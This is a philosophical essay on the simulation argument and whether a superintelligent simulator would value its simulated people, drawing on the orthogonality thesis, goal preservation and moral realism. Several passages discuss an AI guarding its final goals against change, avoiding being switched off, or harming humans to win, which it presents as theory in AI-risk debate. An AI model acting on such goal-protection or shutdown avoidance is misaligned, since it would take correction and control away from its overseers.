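# Would a Superintelligence That Simulates People Share Their Values?

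## The simulation argument and what alignment with simulated people means

The simulation argument, proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, concerns the probability that we live in a computer simulation. *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from the idea that later generations, with computers far more powerful than ours, might run ancestor simulations. These are computer simulations of a civilisation's past, or of variations on that past, detailed enough that the simulated people are conscious. If advanced civilisations run a great many of them, simulated people vastly outnumber everyone else, and anybody with experiences like ours ought to suspect that they are simulated.

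Bostrom did not conclude that we live in a simulation. He concluded that at least one of these propositions is true:

1. Almost all civilisations at our level die out before they reach a "posthuman" stage, at which they would have most of the technology that physical law and the available matter and energy permit.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisation runs a significant number of ancestor simulations.
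3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation, and so, almost certainly, do we.

A person can accept all of this and still doubt that we are simulated, because they expect extinction or a lack of interest in running simulations. In 2003, Bostrom suggested that we spread our confidence roughly evenly over the three possibilities. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025) gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but no number. In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, Schwitzgebel (2024) put his credence at 0.1% to 1%, while that of David Chalmers, who has written a book on the subject, is "at least 25 percent or so." We can ask what a simulator would want without settling any of these figures, but Bostrom's formula helps show where the question comes in.

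### The formula, and where the simulators' values enter it

Suppose that, on average, H people live in a civilisation before it reaches the posthuman stage. A simulation of that whole history then contains about H people as well. So for every H unsimulated people there are H simulated ones multiplied by the average number of ancestor simulations per civilisation. H appears in every term, it cancels, and what remains is:

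f_sim = (f_P · f_I · N_I) / (f_P · f_I · N_I + 1)

The symbols stand for the following:

- f_sim is the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations.
- f_P is the fraction of human-level technological civilisations that survive to the posthuman stage.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations, or that contain at least some individuals with both the interest and the resources.
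- N_I is the average number of ancestor simulations that the interested civilisations run.

The product f_P · f_I · N_I is the number of simulated people for each unsimulated one. Suppose, for illustration, that one civilisation in ten survives, one in a hundred of the survivors is interested in running simulations, and each interested civilisation runs a million of them. The product is then 1,000, and f_sim is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. With the other two numbers unchanged, f_I would have to fall to one in 100,000 to reduce the simulated share to a half. Bostrom estimated that posthuman computers could run ancestor simulations in enormous numbers. If N_I is that large, only an f_P or f_I very close to zero can prevent f_sim from being close to one.

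Bostrom added what he called a bland indifference principle to get from a fraction to a degree of belief. If you know that a fraction x of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you cannot tell from your own experiences which group you are in, your credence that you are simulated should be x. He compared this to a stretch of "junk" DNA with no visible effects. If 30% of the population carry it and you have never had a test, you should be 30% confident that you carry it. Schwitzgebel (2011) objected to this step in an exchange of letters with Bostrom that he published on his blog. He argued that Napoleon has better grounds than a madman for thinking he is Napoleon, however many madmen think the same. Bostrom answered that our credence should at least rise smoothly as the simulated share approaches 100%, since at 100% we could deduce that we are simulated.

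The formula also had an error. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, pointed out that H need not be the same for civilisations that simulate and civilisations that don't. Suppose one civilisation dies out after 900 billion people have lived in it, and another becomes posthuman after 100 billion and then simulates its past once. The formula gives a simulated share of one third, but the true share is 100 billion out of 1,100 billion, or one eleventh. Their simplest repair is to assume that the two kinds of civilisation do not differ in population by an astronomical factor, and they showed that a limit of one million is enough. If simulating civilisations typically have 100 billion people before the posthuman stage, the others would need an average of more than 100 million billion each for the argument to fail, which seems unlikely.

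On the right-hand side, f_P concerns survival. N_I depends partly on how many simulations the simulators want to run, but Bostrom based its size on computing power. The simulators' values enter through f_I, which is close to zero only if almost no advanced civilisation has even one individual with the desire, wealth and freedom to run such simulations. *The Simulation Argument* (Bostrom, 2009) therefore restates the second proposition as a strong convergence, in which almost all mature civilisations lose interest. Either an effective ethical ban or a change in desires would make f_I that small. Posthumans might be so intellectually advanced that simulating their ancestors would teach them nothing, and they might find entertainment a less efficient source of pleasure than directly stimulating the brain's reward centres.

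f_I doesn't capture why anyone is interested in running simulations. A historian testing a theory, a benefactor who wants more people to enjoy being alive and a sadist with a large computer all raise f_I by the same amount. Someone could therefore become quite sure that we are simulated and still know nothing about the simulator's motives except that they were sufficient for running the simulation. There is also a selection effect, because simulators who run many simulations have more people living under them than simulators who run few. The average simulated person therefore lives under the values of a prolific simulator, but we can't tell from the arithmetic whether prolific simulators are also kind.

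### The assumption that simulated people are conscious

None of this would matter to anybody's welfare if simulated people felt nothing. Bostrom assumed they could feel, based on substrate-independence, the view that conscious experience can arise in any physical material that carries out the right computations, silicon as well as nerve cells. He needed only a fairly modest version of this view, in which a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the computational structure of a human brain in fine detail, for instance down to the individual synapse. His argument does not require a program to be conscious merely because it behaves like a human.

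The best-known reason to believe this is a thought experiment that Chalmers described in an interview with Nautilus. Surgeons replace the neurons in a person's brain one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly what the neurons did, until the whole brain is silicon. Chalmers finds it implausible that consciousness would fade along the way or vanish at some particular chip, and most plausible that it would last throughout. If it does, a simulated brain could be conscious too.

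The standard reply is that a simulation of a thing is not the thing. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) likens the claim that a perfect simulation of a mind becomes a mind to the claim that a perfect simulation of a kidney filters blood. This comparison assumes the point in dispute, that consciousness is like filtering blood, which requires actual blood. Consciousness might instead be like addition, which requires no particular material, so a simulated calculator that returns the right sum has really added.

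*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) tries to set out when simulating consciousness would produce real consciousness, as simulating addition produces a real sum. The machine's own physical states must affect one another as the brain's states do, including under disturbances that never actually occur. It is not enough that an observer can read those states as standing for a brain's, as a meteorologist reads numbers in a climate model as air pressure. If consciousness depends on causal organisation of this kind, any system with the same organisation has it too, even if we call that system a simulation. If consciousness depends on electromagnetic fields or on metabolism, a digital copy may well lack it. Supporters of integrated information theory hold that consciousness depends on the cause-and-effect structure of the physical hardware, so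 an ordinary computer could match a conscious system function for function and still not share its experience. The paper does not refute these views, but it shifts the burden of proof to sceptics, who have to name the structure that the simulation lacks.

Godfrey-Smith's *Simulation Scenarios* (2025), a reply to Chalmers, tries to show that some of the reasons people give for believing in substrate neutrality, probably the main ones, are not good. Chalmers had summarized Godfrey-Smith's position as two "sim blockers": conscious humanlike simulations are impossible, and perhaps nobody would want to make many of them anyway.

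We know that we are conscious. If computation cannot produce consciousness, then we are not what Chalmers calls "pure sims", people who exist only inside the program, and our welfare does not depend on a simulator of that kind. (We might still be "bio-sims", with real bodies connected to a virtual world.) The question of how a simulator feels about people like us arises only if something like Bostrom's assumption holds. Even then, a simulation might contain human figures who are not conscious. Bostrom called them "shadow-people", simulated just well enough to fool the others, and he was not sure that they are possible. For questions of welfare, only the conscious people in a simulation count as its inhabitants.

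### What kind of being a simulator would be

A superintelligence is a mind far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Bostrom wrote in the FAQ that the simulators would "presumably" be superintelligent, because otherwise they could hardly have made such a simulation. They probably couldn't simulate every atom of a universe, so they would have to fill in details only when somebody looks and fix inconsistencies as they arise, without the inhabitants noticing. Bostrom expects superintelligent AI to do that work.

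The inference is decent, but it shows only that there must be superintelligence somewhere in the process, not that whoever ordered the simulation is superintelligent. Chalmers told Nautilus that our simulator "might just be a teenage hacker in the next universe up", and Schwitzgebel imagines a foolish adolescent in their parents' basement. A mediocre being could run a world with superintelligent tools, and its wishes would then matter too, to the extent that the tools obeyed. The case where the superintelligence itself decides is simpler, and perhaps also more common if the builders of such machines tend to lose or give up control of them.

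To the people inside a simulation, any of these beings would look like a god, because it made their world, can watch everything in it, and can suspend its laws of nature. Bostrom's original paper therefore calls simulators "omnipotent" and "omniscient", in quotation marks. But a simulator is a natural being, subject to the physics of its own level of reality, which may be base reality (the level that nobody simulates) or another simulation. According to the FAQ, it would not be strictly all-knowing or all-powerful, and it might well be finite. Schwitzgebel makes "god" a relational term, so an entity can be a god in relation to one reality and an ordinary being in another.

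The difference from religion matters most when it comes to goodness. The God of the theistic traditions is perfectly good by definition, and believers argue about how to reconcile that with the world. A simulator need not be good, and its character is a matter of fact that we don't know. With the world's suffering in mind, Schwitzgebel speaks of powerful entities "whose kindness we have little reason to expect". A simulator may also be finite, in which case any computing power it uses to make the people it simulates comfortable is unavailable for other things it wants.

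It would help to know whether the simulators resemble us, because if they were our descendants, we could guess at their values from ours. The 2003 argument concentrates on ancestor simulations, where the simulated people are by definition something like the simulators' forebears. But simulators could also create people quite unlike their ancestors, in worlds quite unlike their own, and Bostrom says in the FAQ that we may be living in one of those simulations. He sees no clear way to estimate how probable it is that the simulators are like us, "other than perhaps by speculating on the motives for creating simulations". An engineer running variations on her civilisation's history will tend to produce people like her ancestors, while an artist or a collector of strange minds might produce anything. We therefore can't infer the simulators' motives from their likeness to us, since we need a view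 about their motives to judge how alike we are. In his letter to Schwitzgebel, Bostrom advised being diffident about working out such motives but "not necessarily completely despairing".

### Three things "aligned" could mean

Philosophers and AI researchers distinguish final goals from instrumental goals, which is useful when speculating about motives. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives survival as an example. Humans mostly seem to value staying alive at least partly for its own sake. An artificial agent might not, but it might still avoid destruction because surviving would help it achieve its other goals. An intelligent agent will usually try to keep its final goals as they are, but it will drop an instrumental goal once that goal stops being useful.

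"Aligned with human values" is the usual phrase for what people want from powerful AI, but it is vaguer than it sounds. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished several things an AI might be aligned with, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. He asked whether an agent should do what a person intends or what is good for them. These can differ even in small matters. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of someone clicking on a link, which shows a kind of preference but may neither benefit them nor reflect what they value.

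Calling a simulator "aligned" with the people it simulates could mean that it cares about their welfare, so that their lives going well is one of its final goals. It could mean that the simulator shares their values and has the same final goals they do, such as truth, justice, or the survival of their culture. Or it could mean only that the simulator treats them well, for reasons that have nothing to do with them.

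Suppose a simulated astronomer is one observation away from proving that her world is a simulation. She values truth above her own peace of mind, and the discovery would make her miserable for the rest of her life. A simulator that cares about her welfare, meaning her happiness, has a reason to spoil the observation or edit her memory of it. A simulator that shares her devotion to truth lets her see it. A simulator that has no concern for her and is only studying how unsimulated civilisations develop also spoils the observation, because people who know they are simulated no longer behave like unsimulated people, which ruins the study. It might also keep plague out of her city if the study needs a working observatory. She couldn't tell this simulator from the one that cares about her welfare until the study ended and it had no further use for her.

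The example depends on one view of welfare. Some philosophers hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied, and on that view the spoiled observation harms her even if she never finds out. Caring about her welfare and sharing her values would then lead to much the same choices. If welfare is instead a matter of pleasure and pain, they can lead to very different choices.

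A simulator counts as value-aligned with its inhabitants if its final goals include their welfare or what they themselves value. The researcher fails this test. It is an indifferent simulator, meaning that its final goals give the inhabitants' welfare no weight for or against. Such a simulator could still treat its inhabitants well for centuries.

A simulator could share the values of the people it simulates without doing them any good, because many human values refer to whoever holds them. People put their own children and their own country first. A simulator with exactly the same attitudes would put its own children first, and might regard the simulated people much as humans regard laboratory mice. For shared values to do those people any good, the simulator would have to want them to have the things they want.

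### The alignment problem the other way round

In the ordinary alignment problem, humans make the AI. Gabriel divides that problem into a technical part, how to build values into a machine so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values those should be. Both parts assume that people can still choose the AI's values. In a simulation, the AI made the humans, or at least the world they live in, and it had its goals before any of them was born. The inhabitants can't choose the simulator's goals, so they face only the factual question of what those goals are.

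Two of Gabriel's options, alignment with people's instructions and with the intentions behind them, don't apply here, because nobody inside a simulation gives the simulator instructions. We can still ask whether the simulator serves simulated people's preferences, interests or values.

Engineers worry that a machine will misunderstand what people want, and some of the methods Gabriel describes have the machine infer people's goals from their behavior. This problem is much smaller for a simulator, which hardly needs to infer. Bostrom noted that it would have enough computing power to follow the detailed beliefs in every simulated brain at all times, and presumably it could follow the simulated people's wishes and pains as well. If it neglects them, it will seldom be because it doesn't know what they want or feel.

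Human engineers must fit a machine's values to people, but a simulator could also produce agreement by fitting people to itself, either by choosing which history to run or by editing minds directly. Inhabitants who had come to love whatever the simulator wanted from them would share its values perfectly but might still be badly off. A milder version of this happens in human life when people form "adaptive" preferences by adjusting to what their circumstances allow. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* lists such preferences among the reasons why giving people what they seem to want is not enough. So agreement between a simulator and its inhabitants is weak evidence that it cares about them unless one also knows which side adjusted to the other.

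The inhabitants can't set the simulator's goals, so they can only try to predict them. Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence will want. The first is to ask what its designers meant it to want, if they were competent enough to succeed. The second, if it began as a copy of a human mind, is to ask which human motives it has kept. The third is to ask what almost any agent in its position would find useful, whatever its final goals. The first two require facts about another level of reality, which people inside a simulation can only guess at. The third requires much less, but it predicts only instrumental goals, which a simulator could pursue whether or not it cared about its inhabitants.

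## Whether great intelligence would make a simulator good

If intelligence brought good values with it, a simulator's goals would be easy to predict. A mind far better than ours at everything else would also be better at ethics, would see that the people it had made matter, and would look after them. Armstrong noted in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) that people surprisingly often argue that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally.

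Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* sets out the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom describes a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. A superintelligence that wants people to flourish is as far along the intelligence axis as the paperclip maximizer, the stock example of a superintelligence whose final goal has nothing to do with human welfare. The paperclip maximizer is extremely good at achieving its goal, which is for there to be as many paperclips as possible.

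Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. "Wisdom" covers more than this, since we hardly call people wise unless they also want decent things. Defining intelligence to include wisdom would make a superintelligence good by definition, but we can infer a simulator's abilities only from its job, which is to run a world full of conscious people without their noticing that it is simulated. That job takes planning and a great deal of engineering, but whether it also takes wisdom is still in question.

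The thesis has exceptions. An agent that wants above all to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and a very simple mind may have no room for a complicated goal. Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false taken literally and defends a restricted version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal isn't too complex to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. These exceptions don't help the inhabitants of a simulation, because a goal that leaves them out is no more complex than one that includes them and need not refer to the agent's intelligence.

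### Knowing what is good and wanting it

One argument for the thesis draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Suppose a simulator foresees with perfect accuracy that a drought will kill a million of its inhabitants. It knows exactly how much rain would prevent the famine, and it understands starvation better than any doctor. On Hume's view, this knowledge alone doesn't move it to send rain. The same knowledge would be just as useful to a simulator studying grain prices as to one that wanted to save everyone. If Hume was right, greater intelligence gives an agent more beliefs and more accurate ones, but no new final goals.

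Many philosophers think Hume was wrong and that some beliefs, especially moral ones, do motivate. Bostrom argues that the thesis could still hold if they are right. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override the motivation from its moral beliefs. It might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Or it might be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, yet still steer the world very effectively towards some outcome. The first possibility is the easiest to accept, because people act against their moral beliefs every day. A simulator could feel some motivation to send the rain but a stronger desire to finish its study.

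Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference". This man cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care at all about pains that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, and perhaps it is, but the man could still be a brilliant planner who schedules his surgery for Tuesdays whenever he can. A simulator that cared about every conscious being except those inside its simulations might be irrational in the same way, without being any less able to run them.

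### Whether agents with strange goals can exist

The variety among clever people suggests that clever agents with odd or callous goals are possible. Armstrong lists scientists from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, and adds a few, such as Shirō Ishii, who did real evil. He treats this only as a hint, and it is a weak one, because all humans are very similar compared with the range of possible minds. Bostrom illustrates this with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different to us but had nearly identical brains by that standard. If anything, the differences among humans understate how much the goals of intelligent agents could vary. An alien that had evolved might at least care about food, injury or its offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake.

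Armstrong's main argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI receives a reward signal and chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible, and in theory no other agent does significantly better. Any measurable goal can supply the signal, so there is an ideal agent for paperclips and another for human happiness. No real computer can run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines such an agent designing a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue the same goal. If the design succeeds, a real agent with that goal is possible.

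Anyone who denies this must hold that for some goal G, no efficient agent with that goal can exist in the real world. It would follow that a human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive to build one would still fail, and that no training or evolution could ever produce one. These are very strong claims. But the use of AIXI deserves some suspicion, since it could hardly have given a different result. Müller and Cannon (2021) point out in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that agents of this type cannot revise their reward functions. AIXI shows that we can describe a superb planner whose goals never respond to reflection, but not whether a mind that does reflect could keep such goals.

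A second argument of Armstrong's avoids some of this difficulty. Suppose an agent of ordinary human intelligence has goal G and access to an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. The agent asks the oracle what each of its options would lead to and picks the one that best achieves G. Together they make a superintelligent system with goal G, whatever G is. To rule this out, we would have to say that nobody can build an oracle, or that it would refuse to answer people with bad aims. Yet any superintelligence must already be able to predict the results of its own actions, and it would be odd if that skill worked only for the benevolent. In the simulation case, the ordinary agent could be the teenage hacker from the next universe up, who wouldn't need to understand ethics, or much physics, if he could ask the oracle how to run a world.

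Reinforcement learning also provides some practical evidence. Engineers write a reward function, a rule for scoring what a system does, and the system learns by trial and error to get high scores. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), points out that engineers can train a system to become excellent at maximising almost any reward function, including a silly one. Some game-playing systems have found ways to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether the same holds for a superintelligence. Perhaps only certain reward functions can produce an agent that solves a wide range of complex problems in the real world. Broad competence would then limit an agent's goals to some extent, but showing that the remaining goals were kind would take a further argument.

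### Why a capable agent would keep the goals it has

A simulator might start out indifferent and grow out of it, as children grow out of pulling the legs off insects. But Bostrom argues that an agent with almost any final goal has a reason to prevent changes to that goal, because it is more likely to achieve what it wants now if it still wants it later.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) imagines a paperclip maximizer prompted to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips each would lead to, and keeping its present goal will almost always lead to more. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a powerful intellect couldn't see past its narrow view and recognize that ecosystems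 are worth more. Häggström replied that if it did, paperclips had never been its final goal, because it must have wanted them only until it found something worthier.

Agents sometimes have reasons to change their final goals. Bostrom mentions an agent that makes itself honest so that others will trust it, and one whose final goals already include becoming compassionate. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and offers to build and maintain a mountain of 100 million billion paperclips if the maximizer adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip in reach. The maximizer accepts for the sake of the paperclips. The inhabitants of a simulation can't make such an offer, because everything they could give the simulator or threaten to destroy is already running on its hardware.

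This also weakens one of the routes from intelligence to kindness that Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered and found insufficient or unlikely for an AI that nobody had deliberately designed to be benevolent. An intelligent agent might treat people well because it benefits from doing so, because it has acquired a lasting disposition to be kind, or because it comes to value human welfare for its own sake. The first route depends on what others can do in return. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon 2010), a summary of a talk by Fox, attributes this to their capacity to monitor, punish and reward the agent, which humans may not have over a superintelligence. Simulated people can't even detect their simulator, so if it ever benefits from being kind to them, the benefit has to come from someone or something outside the simulation.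 The other two routes require the agent itself to change, and an agent that protects its goals will resist changes that would make it less likely to achieve them.

Human behavior casts some doubt on the argument from goal protection. People reflect on their goals and sometimes replace them without first checking that the new goals will serve the old ones. Bostrom gives the example of a person who doesn't like children but decides to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake. He suggests that we may let our values drift because we don't know precisely what they are. Dung offers two replies. The first is that our real final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. The second is that humans and machines may simply differ, with final goals independent of intelligence in a machine but not in a person. The first reply seems strained, since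 people have starved themselves for a cause. The second is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion depend on the kind of mind. A simulator with one explicit final goal has strong reason to guard it, but one that began as a copy of a human brain, with a jumble of wishes it only partly understood, might change considerably over a long life of reflection, for better or worse.

### If there are moral truths, would a superintelligence follow them?

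The best case against the thesis begins with moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, whatever anybody thinks of them. Torturing people for fun would then be wrong in much the way that seven is prime. The argument runs:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
3. Anyone who recognises such a truth is moved to act on it.

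If all three premises hold, a superintelligence knows what is right and does it. Philosophers call the third premise moral internalism. Häggström calls the three together the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and he is sceptical of it. But he admits that, if true, it would defeat most of his reasoning about the paperclip maximizer. He also admits that his reply to Lindenfors was a little circular, because it assumed that an agent can have a fixed final goal unrelated to morality, which the realist denies.

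Premises 1 and 3 both have substantial support among philosophers. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. This makes sense, since if moral truths are facts like any other, it is hard to explain why merely knowing them should make people want something.

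The argument also needs a very strong version of the third premise. Many internalists hold only that a moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a simulator may be neither. Others allow that other motives can override the moral one. On either view, a superintelligence could know that it ought to end the drought and still not end it.

Dung grants the strong version of internalism, on which a sincere moral judgement always motivates, and argues that even this doesn't help. The test case is the amoralist, such as a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers on our duties but feels no inclination to perform them. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist but deny that she makes genuine moral judgements. When she says "I ought to help", she may mean only that helping is what other people call right. A superintelligence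 might likewise say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. The internalist would conclude only that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting".

A realist can answer that if such a machine can't make genuine moral judgements, there are truths it doesn't grasp, so it isn't superintelligent in every domain. The essay *The domain of orthogonality* makes a related objection, that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph, contrary to what he claims. Bostrom holds that an agent could be an impeccable planner and yet lack some faculty that a full understanding of morality requires. If the realist is right that we shouldn't call this agent a superintelligence, we can no longer assume that the simulator is one, because running a simulation doesn't seem to require the missing faculty. The realist can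 therefore keep the link between superintelligence and goodness only by making it less certain that a superintelligence is in charge of us.

### Müller and Cannon on two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon believe that a confusion of this sort affects the whole debate. The standard argument that AI threatens human survival has two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of our control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both but think that "intelligence" changes its meaning between them, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. The first premise concerns general intelligence, the wide-ranging kind that humans have, but at a higher level. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

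Müller and Cannon argue that general intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. A foot soldier has to find good ways of carrying out an order, but a general has to keep asking what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. Likewise, an adult playing chess with a small child may notice that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a far more intelligent being should be unable to ask whether making paperclips is worth doing.

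Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary super-version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Those who fear AI suppose it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. They don't suppose it could realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that its insight would stop there.

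We can make the same mistake when we reason about simulators. We infer that a simulator is superintelligent because running a world is difficult, and then we apply a thesis about means and ends to it. But a simulator would also seem to need general intelligence, because it has to understand the people it simulates. If Bostrom is right that it can follow every belief in every simulated brain, it has followed every argument that simulated philosophers have made about how to treat the powerless.

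Häggström replies that a thought can be "accessible" to an agent in two senses: the agent may be able to consider it, or may also be able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can certainly consider whether some things matter more than Go. Whether it will agree depends on what "matter" means. If the standard is its own goal, nothing matters more than Go, and high intelligence will keep it from believing otherwise, as it will with other false beliefs. If the standard is something else, such as the total of pleasure minus pain, it may well agree but see no connection to Go. Only an objective standard that also motivates it would change its behaviour, which brings us back to the Tall Order. Dung answers that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from the ability to reason about morality, so a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers ever and have no interest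 in following them.

These replies seem right but incomplete. Müller and Cannon are also right that a generally intelligent agent may examine what it is doing. Häggström accepts that a superintelligence could do this, but says that how often it would is unclear and may depend on its design. What it does with the results depends on what it already cares about. How often a simulator examines what it is doing and what it cares about both depend on how it is made, and we can't infer either from its intelligence.

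### A true morality might not favour people

Even if the orthogonality thesis is false, and every superintelligence discovers the true morality and obeys it, simulated people could still be in trouble, because we don't know what the true morality is.

Hedonistic utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. If it is true, a superintelligence has a strong reason to turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are almost certainly far from that arrangement. Häggström points out that the Tall Order would then doom us. He recalls a compromise from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which humanity keeps the Milky Way while nearly all the other accessible galaxies become hedonium. But that compromise was for people who could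 still choose a machine's values, which a simulator's inhabitants can't do. If the hardware that supports one ordinary human life could support a thousand times as much pleasure in some other form, a hedonistic simulator would need a special reason to keep the human.

Such a simulator counts the inhabitants' pleasure among the things it wants, so it isn't indifferent to them. It is value-aligned with them in the sense defined earlier, though it will sacrifice them whenever it can get more pleasure elsewhere. Under some moralities, a simulator could also be both perfectly good and indifferent. If only knowledge or beauty had ultimate value, a righteous simulator would give the inhabitants' welfare no weight. This is hard to believe, but any confidence that welfare matters rests on our own moral judgement, and the argument was that a superintelligence's judgement is better than ours.

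A superintelligence guided by sympathy rather than moral theory might still not favour humans. Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, describes a superintelligence with a "God-like" ability to take the perspective of others, but he doesn't expect it to be friendly to humans in particular, any more than to some favoured race. He finds it unclear how a benevolent superintelligence could want "omnivorous killer apes in our current guise" to exist at all. His doubt is fair from the perspective of the animals we eat. A being that sympathised equally with everything that can suffer might well change human life a great deal, and we might dislike some of the changes.

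### From a possible simulator to a probable one

The arguments for the orthogonality thesis make it very plausible that a superintelligent simulator could be indifferent to its inhabitants. But we can't conclude from superintelligence alone that a simulator is either kind or indifferent. The thesis also allows for equally intelligent simulators that love the people they make, and it doesn't imply anything about how many simulators of each kind actually exist. Bostrom said explicitly that his claim was about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and that a possible combination may still be hard to build.

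The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes a "switcheroo" in which writers defend the modest claim that hostile AI is theoretically possible, then go on as if they had shown that it is likely. Very few of the countless possible goals include human welfare, but this would make a superintelligence unlikely to care about it only if goals were assigned at random. Hardly any of the possible arrangements of bricks are houses, yet most of the bricks we see in towns are in buildings, because somebody put them there for a purpose.

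The superintelligences that simulate people may also be an unusual sample of all superintelligences. Suppose that 90 out of 100 superintelligences are indifferent to beings like us and 10 care about them. Half of the caring ones run simulations of people, but only one in a hundred of the indifferent ones does, and every simulator runs the same number of simulations. There are then, on average, 5 caring simulators and 0.9 indifferent ones, so about 85% of simulated people live under one that cares. If half of the indifferent ones run simulations too, there are 45 indifferent simulators, and the figure drops to 10%. The orthogonality thesis is equally true in both cases. The proportion of people who live under a caring simulator depends on how superintelligences come by their goals and which goals lead them to simulate people.

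Häggström credits Armstrong with the suggestion that we think of an agent's goals as changing while it reflects, until they settle. They could settle on almost anything if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only on the true morality if the Tall Order is right. There might also be a moderate number of possible final sets of goals, and the one an agent reached would depend on the goals it started with. Armstrong argued in his own paper that convergence on a small set of goals is very unlikely, because designers who foresaw it would do everything they could to prevent it, and immoral designers would try to make an AI that ignored morality.

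The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, is more hopeful. He suggested in 2020 that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, engineers couldn't easily remove the ethical part from a highly intelligent system without damaging the rest. Dung replies that understanding morality isn't the same as being motivated by it. That is a good reply if "responding" just means noticing. If it also means caring, callous superintelligences would be rare under Railton's hypothesis, even if the orthogonality thesis is true. But the evidence comes from human brains, and it may not apply to minds that developed differently.

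Bostrom describes three ways of predicting what a superintelligence will do, which are to look at its design, to look at what it inherits, and to ask what would be useful to almost any agent. The third becomes more reliable as the agent becomes more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is better at seeing what would help it. But we can use it to predict only instrumental goals, so we have to look to design and inheritance for the final ones.

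The more intelligent a machine is, the more resourcefully it will pursue whatever goal its builders gave it. This would benefit simulated people if the builders were competent and wanted the machine to protect them. Bostrom thought it possible to build a superintelligence that values human welfare, but "probably technically easier" to build one whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Armstrong adds that builders may give a machine exactly the goal they specified and only later realise that they wanted something else, a problem familiar to programmers. A simulator might still be pursuing such a goal after its makers had come to regret it and died.

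A superintelligence copied from a human brain might inherit human motives, including the concern for strangers that many people have gradually learned to extend more widely. Bostrom advises caution even here, because copying the brain, or later enhancing the copy to superintelligence, could corrupt its values. Something like inheritance may also occur without copying. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has considered a "practical" orthogonality thesis. He grants that a superintelligence could care about nothing but paperclips, but asks which values are likely in one that learned from human writing. We can ask the same about a simulator if we are willing to guess who made it and what they left for it to learn from.

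## Values a simulator might inherit from its makers

However many levels of simulation there are, the top one presumably contains a species that nobody designed. That species or its descendants made the first simulator, and a simulator could inherit its values from them. A simulator might be the makers' descendants enhanced to superintelligence, an AI that carries out those descendants' wishes, or an AI whose makers tried to set its goals and got them wrong.

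### Descendants, servants and accidents

Enhanced descendants of humans would keep only the values that survive enhancement and the passage of time. If they care about everyone who can suffer, they will probably treat simulated people well. But one willing individual with enough resources can still run a simulation that the others object to. If 99% of the descendants were horrified by a simulated famine, they would still have to stop the other 1% from running one to protect the simulated people.

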